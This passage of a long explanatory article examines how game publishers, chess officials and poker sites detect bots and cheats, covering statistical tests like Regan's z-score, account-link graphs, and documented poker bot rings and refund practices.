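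Testing a bot detector against a publisher's ban list measures how closely it agrees with the publisher's existing methods, including their mistakes. Suppose a game has 10,000 characters, including 1,000 bots, and the publisher has banned 600 of the bots. A new detector flags 900 bots and no humans. If it catches banned and unbanned bots at the same rate, 360 of the bots it flags will be counted as false positives, and only 60% of its flags will appear correct. A detector that merely reproduced the ban list would get a perfect score while missing 400 bots.

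Kang and colleagues acknowledged that their list of bots was incomplete. NCSoft blocked accounts that had many penalty points for abnormal activity, but some bots could avoid accumulating enough to be blocked. When the researchers examined their supposed false positives more closely, they found bots among them. They also suspected that some of the listed accounts their detector had missed belonged to people who used a bot only occasionally.

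The labels can spread from one study to the next. A web page for the data, *Game bot detection using user behavioral characteristics*, points readers to other papers that used it. According to Park and colleagues, NCSoft corrected some labels when customers' enquiries or other information showed that an account was not a bot. These corrections remove false accusations but leave missed bots mislabelled, because only wrongly banned customers have a reason to complain.

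Some researchers labelled bots without relying on the ban list. Gianvecchio and colleagues ran the bot themselves, so they were sure of their labels, but they studied only one main program. Chung and colleagues used an unusual feature of Yulgang Online, which sold players an item that let them automate their characters within the rules. The game's records showed exactly who used it. But those players had no reason to hide, so a detector that recognises their bots may do worse against bots whose owners fear a ban.

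Lee and colleagues came closest to an independent check. NCSoft's staff made themselves invisible in the game and watched randomly selected characters. At least two people judged each character separately, and the researchers kept only the unanimous cases. This method could reveal bots that the ban list had missed, but it excluded the ambiguous characters, which a detector is most likely to get wrong.

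### Looking for groups instead of individuals

NCSoft (now NC) has since developed detectors that need no list of known bots. In *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced BotTRep, which searches for characters that move around the game world in the same way. A dozen characters following a repetitive route together are stronger evidence of bots than a single character, which might belong to a dedicated player.

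*A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper version that has been in service since late 2024. It records each character's position every minute and converts a day's movements into a list of numbers, so that characters with similar movements get similar lists. It then looks for groups of at least four characters whose lists are very similar. The researchers chose that minimum after consulting detection specialists and a legal adviser, because one person can hardly control four characters at once for long.

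They tested the new version on two days of logs from two games, with about 45,000 characters in each. At the strictest setting, it put 1,829 characters into groups in one game and 1,966 in the other. NC's monitoring criteria confirmed 91% of the groups in the first game and 85% in the second. With a looser setting, those shares fell to 84% and 80%.

A group of characters moving together is only a reason to investigate, since friends may travel together for an evening. Staff therefore watch the characters over many sessions, and the company acts after verifying that someone is controlling them as a group to sell game goods for real money. Staff can also show movement data to a player who disputes a ban, because a picture of several characters following the same path is easier to understand than a score based on 62 features.

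Two of the same researchers also looked for bots that raise characters' levels. In *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, Son and Kim (2025) grouped characters in three mobile games by how many minutes each took to gain each level, up to level 50. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove characters that appeared to be human from the groups, which reduced the average number flagged per day from 92 to 50 in one game, 72 to 47 in another and 130 to 84 in the third. The remaining characters shared more login details, which suggests that a higher proportion of them were bots. But Son and Kim did not establish how many of the removed characters were human, so GPT-4o may have removed some bots too.

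Training a detector without a ban list does not solve the problem of scoring it. NC can check the groups its detectors find, but it cannot use those checks to count the bots that never joined a group. A single bot running its own route would not appear in any cluster, however many hours it played.

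## Evidence from the quality of decisions

Device scans and timing records may show nothing unusual about a bot that plays alone, at normal hours and with humanlike pauses. But if the bot wins, its decisions may be better than a person with that account's history could plausibly make. Chess has the best-documented test for this, because an engine can grade every move and serious players have official ratings to compare the grades with.

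### What a player of a given rating would choose

Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, the title below grandmaster. He told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human* (2022) that he first looked into a cheating allegation in 2006, when the manager of one player in the world championship match published statistics against the other. According to Time, his method is the only one that the international chess federation, FIDE, has approved. Chess.com and Lichess have not published how their detection systems work in detail, as Oxera's *Computer move?* points out, so most public knowledge of this kind of evidence comes from Regan.

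FIDE could not ban everyone who agrees with an engine on 70% of moves, because the match rate depends on the player's strength and on the positions. Regan's slides for the federation, *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (2013), put the average rate at 45.8% for players rated 2000 (strong amateurs) and 57.8% for players rated 2800 (world-championship calibre). Mikhail Tal and Anatoly Karpov shared first place at Montreal in 1979, but Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves and Karpov on 49.9%. Regan's model predicted about half of that gap, with rates of 56.8% and 51.0%, presumably because Tal had more positions with one clearly best move.

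To make such predictions, the model starts with an engine's value for each legal move, measured in pawns. It "knows nothing else" about chess, according to Regan's slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, apart from how those values change as the engine searches deeper. It then turns the values into probabilities, using numbers that describe the player's skill. In the 2013 version, which developed the formulas that Regan and Haworth (2011) tested in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, the rule was:

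log(1/p₁) / log(1/pᵢ) = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

Here p₁ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's top-rated move, pᵢ is the probability of another move, and δᵢ is how much worse that move is. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. A smaller s means the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a larger c means the player makes fewer big mistakes.

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, and the second and third are 0.05 and 0.2 pawns worse than the best. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the player chooses them about 57%, 32% and 10% of the time. If s is 0.2, which describes a weaker player, the figures become 51%, 33% and 16%. (These settings are invented, but the calculation is the real one.)

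Regan found s and c for each rating by fitting the model to games in which both players had nearly that rating, such as 2690 to 2710 for a rating of 2700. He left out the first eight moves, which players often know by heart, as well as repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

### From matches to a z-score

The probability of the engine's favourite move varies from position to position. Adding these probabilities gives the number of matches to expect from an honest player of that rating. The z-score then measures how far the actual number is from the expected one, in standard deviations:

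z = (actual matches − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

If the model gives a player a 50% chance of matching on each of 200 positions, the expected number of matches is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1 matches (about 3.5 percentage points). A player who matches on 65% of the positions has 130 matches, 30 more than expected, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2.

This calculation assumes that matches are independent. Real players follow plans that last several moves, so one good or bad idea can produce a run of matches or misses. If that made the true standard deviation 20% larger, the same result would give a z of only 3.5. Regan therefore corrects for dependence after the basic calculation. He also checks the model on millions of randomised trials with artificial "Frankenstein Players" to make sure that the z-scores follow a normal distribution at every rating, as he describes in *Cheating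 Detection and Player Estimation*.

The model runs a similar test on average error, the value a player loses per move compared with the engine's choice. This test is less sensitive to which engine the player may have used, because engines often disagree about which of two nearly equal moves is better but all avoid large errors such as giving away a rook. Regan can also reverse the calculation to find the rating that best explains a set of moves. He calls this rating an Intrinsic Performance Rating.

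In 2013 Regan proposed that a z-score of 3 should prompt officials to watch a player more closely, or count as support for other evidence. He thought a score should exceed 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5, to stand alone as evidence of cheating. In *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), Turk and Polson put the threshold for a flag at about 4 in practice. The player in the example would therefore deserve an investigation but not an automatic ban, especially since a few honest players will reach 4 by luck if enough games are tested. Regan has deliberately made it hard to treat the score as a verdict. He writes in *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026) that the automated stage only screens players and is "not for judgment", and that a person has to run the full test by hand.

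The French grandmaster Sébastien Feller played nine games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. In 2012 Cyril Marzolo confessed to helping him cheat on most moves of four of them, though Feller denied cheating. On the 71 moves in question, Regan expected 60.1% to match the engine's choices and found that 71.8% did, a z-score of only 2.18. Marzolo may have used a different engine from the one Regan compared the moves with. The test of average error gave a z-score of 3.37, and the intrinsic rating was 3240, far above any human's. In the other five games Feller matched the engine less often than expected. The match-rate z-score would have supported a confession but was much too low to establish cheating without one, and without Marzolo nobody would have known which four games to analyze separately.

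An investigator who chooses positions carelessly can make almost any player look assisted. Regan examined players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. Their intrinsic rating was about 3235 on moves that took them ten seconds or less, and 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. The difference arose because people move quickly when the answer is obvious and slowly when they are in trouble, not because they were using engines. A collection of fast, accurate moves is therefore weak evidence by itself. So is a single brilliant game. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), which tried to detect cheating from one game record, noted that such a test would flag some historic games in which cheating was impossible.

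### Comparing a poker account with a solver

Regan and Haworth thought their approach could work in other settings where the options have well-defined values. Poker is an obvious candidate, since a solver can estimate what each bet, call or fold is worth. But good poker strategy is partly random. A solver may recommend betting a given hand 60% of the time and checking (declining to bet) the other 40%, so that opponents can't infer the hand from the action. A site therefore can't compare a single bet with the solver's choice as it could a chess move, and has to compare the player's betting frequencies with the solver's over many similar hands.

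If an account faces that decision 400 times and follows the solver exactly, the standard deviation of its betting rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 points, so it should usually bet between 55% and 65% of the time. An account that bets 75% of the time is about six standard deviations away, so the site can be confident that it is not following the solver here. A rate of 61% is only weak evidence that an account is following the solver, because plenty of people will land near 60% by habit or accident. The evidence becomes strong only if the account stays close to the solver across hundreds of different situations, including rare ones.

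The site can make this comparison better than players can because its server records every hand, including those folded without being shown. It can therefore check whether the account bets the right hands as well as the right number of them. It can also estimate how much money each departure from the solver's strategy cost, which is poker's equivalent of average error in chess.

Many bots play nothing like a solver. The ones that Trebek exploited folded nearly every time he raised, so a site comparing them with near-perfect play would have seen only that they played badly. A site can find such bots by comparing accounts with each other. Suppose two accounts run the same program, which raises 22% of the time in a certain position, and each has played that position 10,000 times. Their recorded rates will typically differ by about 0.6 points through luck, whereas two people chosen at random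 will typically differ by about 7 points if the rates of honest players have a standard deviation of 5 points.

About one pair of honest players in seven would have rates within 1.2 points of each other, so one close match is unremarkable. Close matches on a dozen such rates are much less likely to happen by chance. The probability is still higher than one-seventh multiplied by itself twelve times, because the rates are related. Someone who plays more hands than usual tends to play them all a little differently. Two people may also match because they memorised the same chart from a training course.

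### How many hands a win rate needs

A simpler test looks only at money. Poker players measure a win rate in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Results swing widely, and a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands is a reasonable round figure for the popular no-limit game. If an account wins w big blinds per 100 hands, its expected z-score after N hands, compared with a player who breaks even, is:

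z = (w / 100) × √(N / 100)

The number of hands needed to reach a z of 3 follows from this:

| Win rate, in big blinds per 100 hands | Hands needed for z = 3 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 360,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 |
| 20 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 900 |

The number of hands needed falls with the square of the win rate, so an account that wins twenty times as fast needs only one four-hundredth as many. At 75 hands an hour on one table, 900 hands take 12 hours and 360,000 take 4,800 hours. A site can catch an account with an impossibly high win rate within days, while a bot with a modest profit could play undetected for years, or for months if it used many tables.

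The 360,000 hands would show that the account was truly winning, but many honest players win too. Its win rate would suggest that software was playing only if it exceeded what good humans achieve. If the best regulars at those stakes win 10 big blinds per 100 hands, a bot that wins 5 will not look abnormal on this test however long it plays, while an account that wins 100 will stand out from those regulars after about 1,100 hands. The arithmetic also assumes that hands are independent and that averages over small samples follow a bell curve. The second assumption is only roughly true at 900 hands, when a few enormous pots can decide the result.

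### Tools for finding players who see hidden cards

Early in the superuser scandal, one poker site blocked the cheater based only on how he played. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that the site confiscated $100,000 and refunded players. Patrick Leonard, a professional player who promotes the site, said it caught the account after less than a week of play. He wrote that the staff did not know what the player was doing, "but it was obvious he had more information than other players." He also said that around 100 players had reported suspicions to other sites, which let the account keep winning at rates that were "likely not possible". One professional estimated that he had lost $60,000 to the account in 15 minutes.

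In October, two new tools used this kind of evidence. GGPoker announced its check for unusually high win rates (Mitchell, 2026, *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players*). AceGuardian, an anti-cheating group, released open-source code that analyses hands for signs of a superuser (PokerNews, 2026, *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public*). Players and outside researchers can examine how the code reaches its results instead of relying on a site's assurance.

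Both tools target people who see their opponents' cards. The statistics are the same as for bots, but a superuser is far easier to find, partly because the win rate can be so high and partly because the decisions fit cards that the player should not know. The last shared card in a hand is called the river. Suppose an account faces 40 large bets on the river, of which 20 are bluffs and 20 come from strong hands. An honest player can't tell them apart reliably, and might call 10 of each. If the account calls 16 of the bluffs and only 4 of the strong hands, the difference gives a z of about 3.8 after just 40 decisions. (Good players do read some bluffs correctly, so a careful site would compare the account with them and not with a coin toss.)

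Speed can add to the suspicion. PokerNews' *Are You as Fast as a Superuser?* describes a superuser who made correct river decisions in less than two seconds. A bot that sees only its own cards would pass the test with the 40 bets, however well it played. GGPoker's check would probably miss it too, unless it won much more than good humans do.

### People who studied with solvers

The honest players who are hardest to distinguish from bots are those who have studied with a solver for years, because they are trying to learn to make the same choices it does. A close match to the solver's frequencies can't show whether a player learned the strategy or is consulting a solver during play. If anything, this test will become less useful as training improves.

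Players who memorize a solver's answers will still have gaps. Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, has 1,755 strategically different flops (the first three shared cards), even before any betting on them is considered. A person who learned from a solver should play the common flops well and get worse in unusual positions later in the hand, while someone reading the solver's answers during play should stay about equally accurate throughout. A site can compare an account's accuracy in common and unusual positions, but a talented player who understands the reasons behind the solver's choices will also cope with unfamiliar hands.

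Records from the solver company can help more directly. According to Card Player, poker platforms now log solver queries and compare them with hand histories to find out whether a player looked up a hand during play or reviewed it afterwards. A query about the exact cards on the table, a few seconds before the player acts, would be much better evidence than any frequency. ACR Poker announced in October 2026 that it was cooperating on security with GTO Wizard, which runs a popular online solver. These records would miss a solver installed on the player's own second computer, because it sends no query to anyone.

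Chess has a milder version of the problem. Professionals memorise engine analysis of their openings, often well beyond the eight moves that Regan leaves out. Those moves match the engine's for an innocent reason, so an investigator has to work out where a player's preparation ended before assessing the rest.

### Help on only a few moves

A chess player can benefit from using an engine for only a few moves. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the benefit in games between two copies of an engine that he had weakened to a rating of 1500. With a win worth 1 point and a draw half a point, White averaged 0.51 points without help. One move from the full-strength engine at a well-chosen moment raised that average to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Five engine moves at random moments raised it only to 0.585. Each average came from a million games, so luck hardly affects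 the figures. However, weakened engines may not make the same mistakes as people, and human cheats may not choose their moments so well.

Getting help on two moves per game barely affects a z-score. Suppose a game has 40 usable positions and the model predicts 20 matches, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the player would have missed both moves without help, cheating adds two matches. That gives an average z of 0.6 after one game, and it takes 40 games to reach 4. By then the player's rating may have risen. A score of 0.82 corresponds to an advantage of roughly 260 rating points, and Regan's figures imply that matching increases by about 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points. Once the rating had caught up, the model would predict about 1.6 more matches per game, which would remove most of the excess. The test of average error should do better, since the mistakes worth correcting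 are large, but its baseline would also shift as the rating rose.

Turk and Polson tried to recover what a total throws away. Regan's z-score counts how many good moves a player made, given the positions, but does not change if the good moves swap places with the bad ones. An honest player usually does worse as positions get harder. Someone who consults an engine when in difficulty may do better at just those times. To pick this up, they followed the difficulty c and the move quality q through the game and calculated a quantity called the Lévy area:

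A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)

For example, suppose a player faces three positions with difficulties 0, 1 and 0, and makes one good move with quality 1 and two moves with quality 0. A is +½ if the good move comes last, just after the hard position, and −½ if it comes first. Counting the good moves would not reveal this difference, because there is one in both cases.

They combined this with a test that can run after every game. A player's score starts at 1, and each game multiplies it by a factor that depends on how unusual the game was. An ordinary game might multiply it by 0.64, and one so unusual that only 1% of honest games would match it multiplies it by about 4.5. If the model of honest play is accurate, the factor averages at most 1 for an honest player, who therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often officials check the score.

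In simulated matches of 40 games, with 40 moves analysed per game, the method had almost no chance of catching a cheat who took five engine moves or fewer per game. It caught 15% of those who took eight, 79% of those who took twelve and all of those who took twenty. Keren's weakened engine gained most of its advantage from one or two. Turk and Polson also compared timing with totals, scoring each test by AUC:

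| Simulated help | Totals | Timing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Good moves shifted to suit hard positions | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The combination looks worthwhile, but these players were simulated, and the researchers programmed them to cheat in a way that their measure is suited to detect. In their basic model, the engine-quality move comes one move after the difficult position. If help arrived on the difficult move itself, quality would rise and fall with difficulty, and the Lévy area would be close to zero. Comparing accuracy on hard and easy positions might then work better. Turk and Polson propose trials on real games with known assistance as the next step, and these would show which pattern human cheats leave.

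### Players who improve faster than their ratings

Regan's test compares a player's moves with those predicted from the player's rating, so it can go wrong when the rating is out of date. A fast-improving junior may be rated 2000 but already play like someone rated 2400. By Regan's 2013 figures, the model would predict that the junior finds the engine's move 45.8% of the time, while the junior would find it 51.8% of the time without cheating. That gap alone produces an average z of 1.7 over 200 positions and 3.8 over 1,000, so adding games, which normally makes a test more reliable, strengthens the false suspicion here.

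The pandemic made this problem widespread. *Pandemic Lag* (2021), a post on a blog Regan co-wrote, described official ratings as almost entirely frozen for 15 months while young players kept learning. But the lag is not universal. At the 2024 World Cadet Championships, the children in the two under-8 sections had an average rating of 1596, and Regan measured their play over the first three rounds at 1525, give or take 45. An official who assumed every child was underrated would have been too ready to excuse suspiciously strong play.

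An investigator can replace the old rating with an estimate from the junior's recent games. That protects an honest player who has improved, but if the junior also cheated in those games, the engine's moves will have inflated the estimate used to judge later ones. Turk and Polson's method has a similar weakness because it compares players with their own earlier games. They warn that improvement can raise an innocent player's score. Games played under supervision give a safer baseline, if the junior has played enough of them recently.

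## Evidence from links between accounts, and the poker rings

A bot that plays only slightly better than its opponents may pass every test of its decisions, but it also earns little, so its operator usually runs many copies. Each copy needs an account, and each account needs a device, a way to deposit and withdraw money, and a program to choose its actions. Providing separate ones for every account is expensive, so operators reuse them. A venue that compares accounts can then find links it would miss by studying each account alone.

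### Turning links into a graph

An investigator can draw each account as a point and join two points with a line if the accounts share something or send each other money. Mathematicians call such a drawing a graph. Some lines should count for more than others, because honest strangers have many things in common. On a site with a million accounts, 5,000 might connect through the same mobile network's address, while only two withdraw money to the same bank card. One way to weight a shared trait is:

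weight = log₂(all accounts / accounts that share the trait)

The mobile address gets a weight of 7.6 and the card gets 18.9.

Accounts that share no device or card may still run the same program. To measure how differently two accounts play, an investigator can compute the distance between them:

d = √( Σ ((xᵢ − yᵢ) / sᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two accounts' figures for one statistic, such as how often they raise from a certain position, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of that statistic among honest players. In the earlier example, two copies of a program typically differed by 0.6 points on a rate whose standard deviation was 5 points. If the same were true of 28 uncorrelated statistics, the distance would be about 0.6 between the copies and about 7.5 between two random people. Real poker statistics are correlated, so some honest pairs are much closer than 7.5.

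Seating can also link accounts. Someone who owns two bots has a reason to keep them at separate tables, because they gain nothing by winning each other's chips and pay rake on every pot. If 20 tables are running and two accounts each pick one at random on 200 evenings, they should meet about ten times, and the chance that they never meet is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. But 2,000 regular players form almost two million pairs, and if they all played on those evenings, chance alone would keep about 70 pairs apart. Accounts that share their hidden cards sit together unusually often. Neither pattern helps much in tournaments, where the server assigns the seats.

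Every one of these links can have an innocent explanation:

| Link | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Same device or home address | Siblings, or students in a shared house |
| Very similar play | Two people who took the same training course |
| Never at the same table | Two strong players who both look for weak opponents |
| Money going to one person | A backer who pays several players' entry fees for a share of the winnings |

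A cluster becomes suspicious when the same accounts are linked in several of these ways. If most of the 66 pairs among twelve accounts play almost identically, avoid each other and withdraw to the same two wallets, a shared house is no longer a good explanation.

Investigators also have to be careful about chains of links. If account A shares a laptop with B, and B once sent money to C, a simple grouping program will put all three together even though A and C have no direct link. An honest flatmate could lose an account this way. Requiring each account to have several links to the rest of the cluster reduces that risk, but it also misses some of the ring's less connected accounts.

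### Goods that flow to one account

Role-playing games provide the clearest graphs because their servers record every trade. Gold farmers collect game currency and equipment to sell for real money, which most publishers forbid. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) examined about six million trades in one popular game. The researchers compared these trades with sales on a market outside the game to work out which ones customers had paid for in real money.

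In a typical gold-farming group, many farmers played full time and handed what they collected to one of a few "bankers", who sold it to customers. On a graph, this looks like a star with a banker in the middle. Other groups passed goods along a chain of accounts. The researchers drew a new trading network for each week of a year and found that a few groups came to control most of the market.

In an ordinary trade, goods are exchanged for payment. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017), which traced goods taken from stolen game accounts, found many trades with no payment in return. In one group, four accounts collected goods and game money and passed them to a fifth, which stored them and sent them on. A single trade of this kind looks the same in the records as a gift between friends, so a publisher needs to look for repeated one-way trades that lead to the same account.

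If 30 farmers in a star supply one banker, banning five farmers removes a sixth of the group's production, while banning the banker interrupts all 30 and may capture the stored goods. The publisher may never find the banker if it bans each farmer on sight, but the farming continues while it waits.

Poker players can pass chips to each other by losing pots on purpose, but a bot ring doesn't have to do this. Each account can instead withdraw its own winnings to a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that collects the ring's money outside the game. The site can see where it sent the money, but other players can't.

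### Rings that players found at the tables

Players have had to rely mostly on how accounts behave. Trebek, the player who won money from three bots before reporting them, found them by comparing dozens of statistics. The bots used identical strategies, and none of the tens of thousands of other players on the site put in more hours, according to TechRadar.

In July 2010 a player called "malloc" posted suspicions about three PokerStars accounts on Two Plus Two, a poker discussion forum. The accounts played alike and at the same stakes, and they had twice moved down to lower stakes after almost the same number of hands. Marcus (2010) recounted in *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!* that other players were unconvinced at first. The case for a ring was eventually based on 28 statistics and the distances between accounts. The matching moves between stakes were useful separate evidence,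 since a shared training course might explain similar betting but would be unlikely to make three people change stakes on the same schedule.

In 2015, forum users uncovered a larger PokerStars ring that played middle-stakes Omaha, a form of poker in which each player gets four hidden cards. They estimated its winnings at about $1.5 million. PokerStars' policy in such cases was to confiscate the offenders' balances, add its own money where it thought this appropriate, and divide the total among players who might have lost. A victim's refund therefore depended partly on how much money the offenders still had in their accounts.

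### Sites that went looking

The poker site partypoker offers the best evidence that a venue can find bots on its own. It closed 277 bot accounts between December 2018 and March 2019, and Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019) put the money returned to players at $735,000. The site had set up a fraud team of former professional players, and GGB News' *PartyPoker Defeats Poker Bots, Reclaims $700,000* credits the team with exposing 75% of recent cases. These are the company's own figures, but it had little reason to understate how many cases came from customers' reports, since it was asking customers for reports as part of the same campaign.

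The team uses some of the same methods as the forum investigators. *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* describes how staff start with accounts that play very large numbers of hands, accounts that play close to a solver's strategy, and groups of accounts with very similar statistics. The site did not explain the later steps, to avoid helping bot operators. It closed 291 accounts in 2024.

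The Winning Poker Network, which includes Americas Cardroom (ACR), took a more open approach in April 2019. In *Important annoucnement from WPN*, a company representative announced a policy for refunding bots' victims (ACR Rep, 2019). The network published the names of eight closed accounts, along with the players it had refunded and the amounts. Players could look up the names in their own records and check whether they had received what they were owed.

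By contrast, when a site publishes only totals, customers have to trust its count. In a press release, 888poker (2024) reported blocking 161 accounts in 2023 and recovering $362,893 for 4,068 players, an average of $89 each. It said it had refunded over $1.2 million since 2021. The 161 accounts include people who used real-time assistance, so the figure isn't a count of bots. The company credited players' reports as well as its own investment in detection. *Top Stories of 2024 #3* reports that the company paid cheated players more than $250,000 in 2024. The smaller sum could mean that there was less cheating, that the site found less of it, or that cheats withdrew their money sooner.

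Sites also dispute players' findings. A forum user named TylerRM accused a bot farm of taking nearly $10 million from ACR's customers and listed 368 accounts. According to the blog of the poker app Pokerrrr, ACR replied that it had cleared more than half of them and had already closed many others. If ACR was right, the list included many honest players. Nobody outside ACR could check, because ACR held the strongest evidence, including payments and hidden cards.

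### A bot franchise

A ring can also hide its links by recruiting more people. In September 2024, Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* described a group of Russian students who first ran a small bot farm with their friends. In 2012 and 2013 their program beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in a computer poker contest. The group, known as Bot Farm Corporation, then franchised the program to partners, who ran their own farms and paid the group a share of the winnings.

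The operation, based in Siberia, brought in $10 million a year and used hundreds of real people to open "clean" accounts, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*. Having a different person open each account with genuine documents can remove the link a site would find if one operator had opened them all. The accounts' shared strategy is another link, and it is harder to remove because the strategy is the product the partners are paying for.

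The group later sold the program to anyone who wanted it, so identical play also became weaker evidence that two accounts share an owner. The accounts may now belong to buyers who have never met. Both would still be bots, but a site that assumed they had one owner might confiscate money from the wrong person.

Players noticed the bots before Bloomberg identified their makers. They complained about losing "over and over in robotic fashion", as the journalist Kit Chellel put it, and sites responded with new defences, which the makers then worked around. The makers told Chellel they now wanted to be part of the solution. One defended their work by saying they were in "a capitalism game" that they had not created. This does not explain why the makers' customers had to pretend to be human, though it may be true of poker in general.

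Leaked records from another bot farm suggest that one site may see only a small part of a ring. SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?* describes a 44-gigabyte leak from August 2020 that covered about 60,000 sessions on 50 sites and $3 million in winnings, an average of 1,200 sessions and $60,000 per site. SEON, which sells fraud-detection software, used the leak to argue that its product could have exposed the farm through shared devices and other links. The demonstration used bots that had already been exposed, so it does not show how many honest customers the same links would have flagged.

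### Two forum investigations

In June 2025 a player known as bob19123 reported on Two Plus Two that he had identified more than 130 suspected bots at WPT Global. According to *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025), he had spent four months sending evidence to the site's security team. The site eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds. It paid him an "integrity reward" of about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500, but did not reimburse his losses. He went public after months of unanswered questions about how many accounts the site had banned and when it would refund players.

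A much larger case followed in October 2026 at QQPK, a site that mainly serves Asian markets under a licence from Anjouan, in the Comoros. Forum members examined about 4.18 million hand histories from July to early October and flagged 2,587 accounts. They asked for an independent security review and said they were not claiming proof that the site itself was involved. QQPK then banned 724 accounts for automated play and serious violations of its terms.

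Three days after the bans, an anonymous analyst published findings from 3.78 million tournament hands. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) summarises them from a report by the news site Deadspin. The data covered 24 million player-hands, counting each player in each hand separately. The analyst attributed about 17.5 million of these, or 73%, to some 12,000 bot accounts, and published 11,469 of the names. The site's first bans would have covered about 6% of that number.

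The 12,000 accounts played 17.5 million player-hands over three months, an average of fewer than 1,500 each. That is too few to measure most of an account's habits precisely, especially in rare situations. A group of accounts can still stand out, because a pattern that looks like luck in one account is hard to explain as luck when thousands share it. Hundreds of the accounts also had names that followed the same templates, which is a separate kind of link.

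To test the method, the analyst applied the same filters to a similarly sized set of PokerStars tournaments and found no matches. Much looser filters matched three players, who all looked like ordinary recreational players. This is good evidence that the filters do not flag poker players in general. It is weaker evidence that they do not flag honest players at QQPK, who may play differently from those at PokerStars. The comparison also can't establish who ran the bots.

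QQPK did not deny that bots had been present. It promised $300,000 in compensation and a fuller report based on its own server records. That is about $26 for each account on the analyst's list, whereas 888poker's refunds for 2023 averaged about $2,250 per blocked account. The stakes and losses may have been very different, so the comparison does not show that QQPK underpaid. The site's records matter because a fair refund depends on who lost how much to which accounts.

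### Did players or venues find the rings first?

Players found the rings before the site did at PokerStars in 2010 and 2015, at WPT Global and at QQPK. The main exception is Partypoker, where the site's fraud team found them. 888poker's totals don't separate the site's discoveries from its customers'. These cases are a biased sample. A player who finds a ring has a strong reason to post about it, because publicity may be the only way to get a refund. A site can close the accounts quietly, so rings that sites find first are less likely to become public.

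The cases therefore can't show that players find most rings, but they do show that sites missed, or failed to act on, large rings that customers could find without access to folded cards, devices or bank details. A site needs stronger proof than the suspicion that can start a forum post, because it may be about to take someone's money. That could explain a delay of a few weeks, but it is a weaker excuse for WPT Global, where one customer kept sending evidence for four months.

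The two kinds of detection work best together. Regular players notice odd accounts because they spend hours playing against them and lose money when they misjudge them. The venue can then trace those accounts' payments and devices. Valve, which publishes the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, banned 970,000 bot accounts after investigations that drew on players' reports, according to TweakTown's *Counter-Strike developer confirms nearly 1 million bots have been banned*.

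Players need records of hands to help detect cheating, and GGPoker's ban on third-party software makes these harder to collect. The forum's discoveries at QQPK relied on tracking programs, as did a review of 32,780 hands by Patrick Howard, a coach who flagged the player at the centre of the superuser scandal. Mullan relays Deadspin's view that the ban was understandable after that scandal but leaves few people outside the company able to examine its games. A site could ban trackers and still allow more outside scrutiny by supplying complete hand histories itself after a delay.

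### Why a venue might not look

In the interview *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), Chellel said that sites lack a commercial incentive to exclude every bot because "they all make money for the poker websites". According to SEON, the leaked bot-farm records show that sites returned $675,000 of the farm's fees through loyalty schemes. If that was 30% of the fees, a rate chosen here only for illustration, the farm paid $2.25 million and the sites kept about $1.6 million.

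Those fees overstate the site's extra income, because the farm also won $3 million, and its opponents might otherwise have kept playing with much of that money, paying rake each time. A site that expects to be in business for ten years should therefore care more about keeping bots out than one that needs busy tables this month. Some private poker clubs have even invited "liquidity bots" to fill empty seats, according to Bloomberg, and the Siberian group started a company, Deeplay, to supply them.

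A site's refund policy affects its incentives to catch bots and disclose them. If the site pays victims only from confiscated balances, a late discovery costs it little, because the victims bear the loss of whatever the bots' operator has withdrawn. If it promises to refund every loss, it has a stronger reason to catch bots early, but also a reason to keep quiet about a ring that has been winning for years. A legal duty to look for bots can change these incentives, as can a rule that someone outside the company must check the refunds.

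The sites deny that they tolerate bots for the fees. In a statement reproduced in GosuGamers' *iPoker releases additional statement to players regarding bot inquiries*, the iPoker network said it closes every account once its security department is satisfied that the account is a bot, "regardless of how much rake the account has contributed". This answers the accusation that iPoker knowingly spares profitable bots, but leaves open how hard the department looks for bots and how much proof it needs.

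## False accusations, base rates and what ban counts show

A venue needs more proof before it closes an account if bots are rare among its customers. When nearly all customers are honest, even a very accurate detector will accuse a lot of innocent people.

### The base-rate problem

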